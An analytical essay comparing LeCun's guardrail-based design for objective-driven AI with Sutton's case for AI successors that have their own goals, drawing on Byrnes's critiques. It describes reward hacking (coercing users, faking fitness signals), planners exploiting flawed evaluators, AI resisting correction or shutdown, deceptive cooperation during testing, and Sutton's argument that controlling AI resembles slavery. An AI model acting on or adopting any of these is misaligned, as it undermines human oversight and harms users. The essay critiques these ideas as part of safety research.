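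With a hard constraint, the robot would reject every plan that passes too close before comparing travel times. It would take the clear route however long it was, and stay put if there was none. Raising the weight to 1,000 only increases the penalty for a close pass. If the machine cannot act outside its limits, as LeCun says, the limits have to be hard constraints, yet the design in his paper adds up weighted penalties. Hard constraints also have a drawback. In a crowded room no route is certain to stay clear, and a robot that accepts no risk will never move, so designers have to decide how much risk to allow.

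Even a hard constraint fails if the world model is wrong. Suppose the model predicts that a person will stand still, but they step backwards. The plan passes the check and the robot hits them. Searching through many plans makes it more likely that such an error will affect the plan chosen. If the check wrongly passes one dangerous plan in a thousand, a planner that considers 10,000 dangerous plans will find about ten that look safe, and will pick one if it is also the quickest. LeCun's slides from both years list planning with inaccurate world models among the problems to solve. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that preprints from his own circle showed that current models are brittle.

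The robot can also do harm that its guardrails don't measure. If its only guardrail measures its distance from people, it can park a trolley across a fire exit without penalty.

### Experiments with hard limits

Engineers have started working on the problem of wrong predictions. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) simulated vehicles that parked themselves using camera images and a world model of LeCun's JEPA type. They used hard constraints, noting that finite penalties do not guarantee that a system will respect its limits.

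Their method adds two networks to the world model. One translates its abstract predictions into the vehicle's movements, and the other marks the unsafe areas in the current image. The researchers measured the errors in the predicted movements on test drives they had kept out of training, and used them to set a safety margin around every predicted path. The planner keeps only the part of a plan that leaves the vehicle able to stop safely, allowing for the margin.

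The full system broke no constraints in 288 trials. With a tractor and trailer, which can jackknife, the version without the shield was unsafe in 34.4% of trials. The shield also raised the rate of successful parking from 60.4% to 82.3%.

This is good evidence that limits can work inside a planner, though 288 trials are not many. If the true failure rate were 1%, 288 trials without a failure would still happen about one time in 18. The mathematical guarantee is also probabilistic, and it assumes that new situations resemble the test drives and that obstacles stay still, though people move. It covers a typical plan, not every candidate the planner considers, so applying it to the chosen plan requires a further assumption. The planner's tendency to choose plans that the model misjudges therefore remains a problem.

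In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) went further by having the system learn the constraint. They labelled images as acceptable or not, trained a network to tell them apart, and set its threshold cautiously to allow for its errors. Their planner also has to stay in situations similar to those in its data. In simulation and on real hardware, it was safer and reached its goals more often than the methods they compared it with.

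These experiments limited things like how high a robot lifts a cube or how far it bends a joint. A simulator can label any number of images for such rules. Neither experiment tested a guardrail against harm in general, which LeCun would need because nobody can list every possible harm in advance.

### Submission and empathy

LeCun suggested two such general guardrails in August 2025, in reply to Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*. Hinton argued that people could not keep smarter machines subservient forever and should hope to be to superintelligence what a baby is to its mother.

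LeCun answered on LinkedIn that Hinton's call for AI with nurturing instincts was a simplified version of what LeCun himself had been saying for years. He wanted engineers to hardwire AI systems so that they could only pursue "objectives we give them", subject to guardrails. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* quotes the post and names submission to humans and empathy as the two guardrails he considers essential. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he would add many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

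The two proposals differ more than LeCun acknowledged. A mother looks after her baby but doesn't take orders from it, so Hinton's proposal lacks the human control LeCun wants to keep. Submission and empathy can also conflict, for instance when someone orders a robot to do something that will hurt them, and the designers would have to decide which comes first.

LeCun compared these guardrails to instincts. He wrote that evolution gave people the drive to care for their children, and that as a side effect they also protect helpless animals of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. He meant this to be encouraging, but it also shows that a hardwired drive can respond to things outside its purpose. An AI's drive to care for people might likewise respond to something other than people.

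### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give brain-like AI good motives, had already argued that nobody knows how to write such a drive. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) begins with the drives that the 2022 paper suggests for the intrinsic cost, including hunger, pain and curiosity. Through instrumental convergence, each gives a machine a reason to escape control. For example, a robot driven to avoid an empty battery is better off if it doesn't need anyone's permission to recharge. Byrnes argues that leaving these drives out would not be enough, because curiosity may be essential to learning, and even a wish to design better solar cells creates the same incentive.

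The paper also suggests kinder drives, such as pleasure at the joy of nearby people, but describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes worked out how engineers might build one. They could pay people to rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions like "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human praising me right now?", train a network to predict the ratings, then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. A machine with this drive could get nearly perfect scores by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. Byrnes uses this example to show how far a high score can be from what the designers wanted, though he does not predict that exact outcome.

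Engineers could add a rule against heroin, but Byrnes thinks this wouldn't fix the underlying problem. The frozen network has to score situations unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to score plans unlike any the machine has tried. Because the planner searches for whatever scores best, it tends to find cases that the network and the critic score wrongly. The parking planner could exploit errors in the same way, but there the researchers could compare its predictions with where the vehicle actually went, whereas no instrument measures whether a machine is truly submissive.

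A reader objected that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's representation of events, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help somewhat, but pointed out that the world model's representations keep changing as it learns, while the module that has to interpret them must never change.

An obvious remedy is to keep the machine in familiar situations, as Nath and colleagues do with their planner. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he expects the simplest versions to severely limit a machine's ability to learn new things and do research. A robot arm doesn't need that ability, but the research staff that LeCun described to Manyika would.

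Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable, because people have kind impulses and some mechanism in the brain must produce them. He guesses that describing this mechanism would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode. He also thinks researchers should stop all other work on LeCun's programme until they have solved the problem. That conclusion is more debatable, because small, weak versions of the machine might be the best place to test a solution.

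### Refining the objectives step by step

LeCun does not seem to have answered Byrnes directly, but his 2024 slides contain a general reply. He writes that people will solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what they intend, "through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems". He adds that people already know how to design objectives for "human and superhuman entities", presumably meaning companies and governments by the latter, and that they call this law-making. His comparison with aircraft also supports trial and error, since engineers did not need a complete theory of safety before the first flight.

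This is a fair answer to anyone who demands a perfect intrinsic cost at the outset. Governments collect taxes even though no legislature has written a perfect tax code. But they rely on closing loopholes every year after people find them, on courts to interpret the rules, and on police who are stronger than the taxpayer. A machine much more capable than its makers would find more loopholes, and the makers might not be able to enforce the correction.

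Trial and error also works only if faults appear during testing. A robot that swings a knife near people will probably do so in the laboratory. But Byrnes worries about a machine that cooperates only because cooperation is useful to it. Such a machine would behave well in the laboratory and stop cooperating when circumstances changed. The method also depends on secure sandboxes, and LeCun himself told Forlini after the 2026 incidents that he thinks many AI companies don't know how to build them.

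Step-by-step refinement is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's 2022 paper, in which he says that nobody may modify the intrinsic cost from outside. The two are consistent if he means that the cost stays fixed in any one machine while designers improve it in the next. Every correction then depends on people being able to switch off the old machine and replace it, so submission would have to work reasonably well from the first version capable of resisting.

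LeCun wants the leading AI systems to be open source, with guardrails that everyone shares. But anyone who can edit a system's code can also remove its guardrails. LeCun answers in his slides that the "Good Guys' AI police" will take down any evil AI. This would protect people only if the police had the stronger machines, which no guardrail can ensure.

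## Sutton's case for AI successors with their own goals

LeCun's plan depends on people, with help from obedient machines, staying stronger than any machine that disobeys. Sutton doesn't expect that to last. In his September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people disagree about how to run the world.
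2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded from four premises that power will pass to AI or to people who have augmented themselves with AI. Patel accepted all four, though some are much more likely to be true than others.

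### How firm the premises are

Sutton is right that no world authority exists that could forbid the research, but governments can stop a single technology without agreeing on how to run the world. In 1987, countries that agreed on little else agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A ban on superintelligence would be far harder, since those chemicals had affordable substitutes, but that does not make it impossible. Sutton also campaigns against central control of AI, which he would not need to do if such control could never happen.

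The premise that researchers will figure out how intelligence works is plausible, because brains produce intelligence from matter. But succession requires only that somebody builds superintelligence, and engineers have already built capable systems, such as LLMs, without understanding them very well. The next step, from human level to superintelligence, seems even more plausible, because there is no known reason for progress to stop at the human level, and LeCun doesn't think it will.

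The claim that intelligence brings power is the weakest of the four. The comparison between species supports it, since chimpanzees now survive largely where people let them. The evidence within human society is poor, because money, votes and armies decide who governs, and the best mathematicians rarely govern. LeCun directly denies the premise when he describes smarter machines as staff. If professors can direct students who are smarter than they are, people can keep power over machines even as the machines become more intelligent.

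Sutton did not explain to Patel how power would pass to AI. Instrumental convergence would explain it, but then he would be relying on the same premise as the doomers. Competition would also explain it. Suppose two companies own equally obedient AI systems. Managers at one company review every decision, while the other lets its AI decide and moves faster. The faster company wins customers and its rivals copy it, until machines make nearly all the decisions without seeking power. LeCun could reply that the owners can still take the decisions back, which is true as long as the machines stay obedient and somebody still understands the business well enough to run it.

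Sutton's conclusion is also very broad. It would come true if a few thousand augmented people ruled everyone else, or if AI ruled and no people were left. He told Patel that the possibilities include bad outcomes, so the prediction alone gives nobody a reason to look forward to that future.

### Why he thinks people should welcome it

Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming succession, which he has given for years. In April 2022, according to Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022), he urged Alberta to aim at understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence. A list of his talks copied on the blog fishpoint includes "AI Alignment and Decentralization" in June 2023 and "AI Succession" that July. In the abstract of his February 2026 UCLA lecture, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he still describes AI as the inevitable next big step in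 the development of the universe.

He explained that idea to Patel as a history in four stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents can make an intelligent child, for example, but they can't explain the child's intelligence. He argued that people will understand the AI they design and can therefore change it in ways and at speeds that replication doesn't allow, and that AI will then design further AI.

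This may well be a major transition, but such transitions can be bad, like the one caused by the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The promise of understanding is also doubtful. Sutton said at MIT in May 2026 that the core of a general AI might take only five pages of code (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). Somebody could understand all five pages and still not know what goals the system would have after years of learning. In a 2025 paper, Sutton and David Silver, a former student of his who worked on AlphaGo, concede that moving away from human data may make AI harder to interpret.

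He also describes AI as humanity's offspring. He told Patel that people can choose to be proud of these descendants and celebrate their achievements, or they can decide "they're not us" and be horrified. He found it odd that something people feel so strongly about is a choice. Even if people can choose how they feel about their successors, that choice won't affect what the successors do.

Another reason is humanity's record, which Sutton called "far from perfect", though perhaps the best there has been. He said people who think the present situation is good will distrust change, but he thinks it is "pretty bad" and is open to change. Patel answered that a Russian fed up with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted.

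Sutton made his moral argument in the June 2023 talk at a conference in Toronto. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton called it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and suggested that some might be more like citizens. He made exceptions for some systems, such as self-driving vehicles. He also thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are best.

The comparison with slavery depends on whether an AI can be wronged, and intelligence alone doesn't show that it can. A chess program is better at winning than any person, yet hardly anyone thinks it's cruel to close the program. Slavery also overrides wishes that the slave already has. LeCun's ideal machine would want only to do its task within its limits, so its owner would have no conflicting wishes to override. Sutton's argument is stronger against restraining a machine that has already developed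 its own interests, and that is a good reason to think carefully before building one.

### Cooperation instead of control

Sutton's political argument is that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that he said this in Singapore in June 2025 and warned that central authorities would take too much power and abuse it. He wants decentralised cooperation, in which agents with different goals find ways to live and work together, as people do. He thinks the dangers come from people, not AI, and that people should therefore work on the environment in which AI develops, rather than on the AI itself, until cooperating comes naturally to it.

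Sutton's worry about concentrated power is serious. Anyone who could fix the goals of every powerful AI would be very close to ruling the world. But many safety measures don't centralise power. For example, a company that tests its own robot before selling it takes no power from anyone else. Human cooperation also depends on some central authority, because strangers sign contracts more readily when a court will enforce them.

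The harder problem is that cooperation may not pay when one side is far stronger. Let T be what the stronger side gains from trade, V the value of everything the weaker side owns, and F the cost of seizing it. For a purely selfish stronger side, trade is better only while

T > V − F

To use invented numbers, suppose the stronger side would gain 30 from trade, while seizing the property would bring it 100 but involve losses of 80. Seizure would net only 20, so the stronger side trades. If its power grows until the losses fall to 10, seizure would net 90. The value of trade may also fall, because a capable enough AI can make what it used to buy. Economists have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, but they were comparing trade with no trade, not with theft.

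Steven Byrnes (2025) replies to Silver and Sutton's paper in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He points out that Europeans could have profited from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but profited more from killing or enslaving them and taking their property. By contrast, he notes, working adults could rob their pets and frail retired parents but don't, because they like having them around. In both cases the weaker side's safety depended on whether the stronger side cared about it.

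At the Toronto conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said there are almost no examples in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed with his wider point that people too readily equate intelligence with dominance. But the claim about history is wrong if it covers animals. Hunters who killed Steller's sea cows for meat, not to dominate them, wiped out the species within about 30 years of Europeans discovering it.

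Sutton could reply that many AI systems will keep each other in check. He told Sequoia Capital's hosts in August 2026 that he expects many minds built to a single design, and he denied that people would become irrelevant. If no single system can learn everything, as the big world hypothesis holds, the machines have a reason to cooperate with one another. But they would cooperate with people only if people still had something to offer or the machines cared about them.

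Byrnes thinks Sutton overlooks this because he sees only two options: building superintelligence as fast as possible, or preventing it forever through a global dictatorship. Byrnes would prefer to build it so that it cares about people. He doesn't believe Sutton wants humanity to die out, and thinks Sutton sees extinction as a downside of the first option, but still better than the second.

### What Sutton concedes

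Patel pressed Sutton on whether kinship should reassure anybody. He said that the Nazis were human too, and that people would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states. That may be true, but people without influence still have a lot to lose from dangerous successors.

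Byrnes acknowledged in the discussion under his post that people hand the world to their children without knowing what the children will do with it. A reader answered that this has worked because later generations could repair the mistakes of earlier ones. That reason for trust would not apply to superintelligent successors that could lock in their values or damage the planet beyond repair.

Sutton agreed with Patel that people should try to make the future good, but he warned against feeling entitled. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future develop as one wants, and advised people to concentrate on their own lives and families. But a bad succession would affect those too, and someone who wants her grandchildren to survive isn't trying to control the whole future.

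Earlier in the interview, Sutton raised a safety problem himself. He imagined an AI that sends out copies to learn new things and then absorbs what they bring back. He said the AI could lose its mind that way, because the new material might contain viruses or "hidden goals". People who worry about powerful AI have much the same concern, though Sutton was describing a danger to the AI itself.

Sutton made his most important concessions at the end. When Patel suggested giving AI prosocial values, Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said parents still teach their children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Sutton accepted that people try to teach children general principles that make good developments more likely. He added that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people".

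If AI can be taught general principles, influencing its goals is not wrong in itself, and Sutton is closer to the safety researchers than he sounds in his speeches. But teaching a child works partly because most children already care what others think and feel. Byrnes argues that an AI trained purely by reinforcement learning would not care unless its designers worked out how to make it care.

The requirement that change be voluntary is even harder to meet. People can't meaningfully consent to something inevitable, because they can't refuse it. A vote would need an institution entitled to decide for humanity, which Sutton's first premise rules out. Even then, a majority could hardly consent on behalf of those who voted against it. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, and succession would never happen.

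Sutton may mean that each small step should be voluntary, as when a patient accepts a brain implant or a company lets an AI run its warehouses. But a series of voluntary choices can produce a result that nobody chose, especially when anyone who declines falls behind. Consent would mean more if people could refuse without losing their livelihoods and could reverse the change later. Somebody would have to protect both of these options against beings more powerful than any person, and Sutton distrusts the sort of authority that might do it.

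### Who sets the reward?

Sutton's support for AI with its own goals is also hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning, in which a designer normally sets the reward. He told Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary". It could be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts, and he would add a reward for understanding the environment better. At MIT he showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and setting itself little problems. His OaK agent would also set itself problems, but it would do so "in pursuit of reward", according to The Tech, and that reward comes from outside the agent.

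This need not make the machine's goals any less its own. People didn't choose the pleasure and pain that evolution gave them, and they still regard their ambitions as theirs. But Sutton objects to alignment by asking whose values the AI should have, and he faces the same question because somebody has to choose the reward in his own design.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give an answer that sounds a lot like LeCun's. They want agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happens in the world, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. To let people steer the agent, they suggest that a neural network compute the reward. In symbols, this is

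r = f(x, u; θ)

Here r is the reward, x is the signals from the environment, u is the agent's interactions with its user, and θ is the network's adjustable weights. The agent learns to maximise r, while the user's feedback adjusts θ. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, with user satisfaction as the top-level goal.

If a user asks the agent to improve their fitness, the network might start by rewarding it for the number of steps the user takes. It can then give more weight to sleep if the user complains of exhaustion. Silver and Sutton argue that the same approach would stop the AI in the well-known story from turning the whole world into paperclips, because signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with people adjusting the goals they set one another, and admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".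 They acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, but hope that the time needed for real-world experiments will limit how fast AI can improve itself.

Byrnes objects that an agent could cheat on every version of this reward. An agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or threaten to kill the user unless they exercise. If it were rewarded for positive feedback, it could force the user to give it. Byrnes pictures the bi-level scheme as a pair of buttons marked "good" and "bad" that adjust the weights on a hundred signals. He argues that a clever method of choosing the weights doesn't help if every possible combination is dangerous.

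Byrnes accepts that correction works on today's systems, where engineers can switch the agent off, change the reward and try again. It stops working when an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it. He compares this to packing a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed. He also warns that what an agent has learned to want can differ from what its reward function rewards. Many people refuse an addictive drug although taking it would be rewarding, and some people with addictions take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding. An agent might likewise edit its own reward function, which would make its aims hard for its designers to predict.

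Byrnes claims that all the possible rewards are dangerous, but his examples can't prove this, and he admits that he had to guess at some details of the scheme. Still, Silver and Sutton assume in their paperclip story that the machine will let people change its reward, and they don't explain why it would. Russell found the same gap in LeCun's position in 2019.

### A request from a more capable machine

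Sutton and LeCun do not seem to have debated control of AI with each other in public. NUS News reports that both lectured in the same series at the National University of Singapore in 2025, but on separate occasions. Any comparison must therefore use statements they made separately, and their answers to the following case are inferences, not positions that either man has taken.

Suppose a drug company owns an AI that plans research better than any of its scientists. After finishing all its assigned work, the AI asks to spend a tenth of its computing time studying how whales communicate, a goal nobody gave it.

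LeCun's position implies that the company decides. He told Manyika that scientists need a long leash, so a sensible owner might well agree to the whale project, which would then be a goal that a person had approved. If the owner refuses, the AI has to drop the idea, however good its reasons. Engineers should also find out where the request came from, since a machine of LeCun's design should pursue only what its cost functions call for. The request might come from a harmless curiosity term or be a way to get computing time for something else. The owner may not be able to tell which, because the AI is better at research than anyone who could check.

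Sutton's remarks in Toronto imply that the company should at least ask whether this AI has become more like a citizen than a tool. If it has, refusing its request merely because the company owns the AI would look like the slavery he condemned. But cooperation has to be voluntary on both sides, so the company wouldn't have to give away its computing time. The AI could offer something in return, such as finishing the next project early.

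His paper with Silver suggests a different answer, in which the company expresses its dissatisfaction and the reward function adapts until the AI no longer cares about whales. That would be routine maintenance if the AI were a tool, but close to brainwashing if it were a citizen. Sutton does not appear to have said how to tell when an AI has gone from tool to citizen, and a company that profits from the AI's work would have an incentive to decide that it hasn't happened yet.
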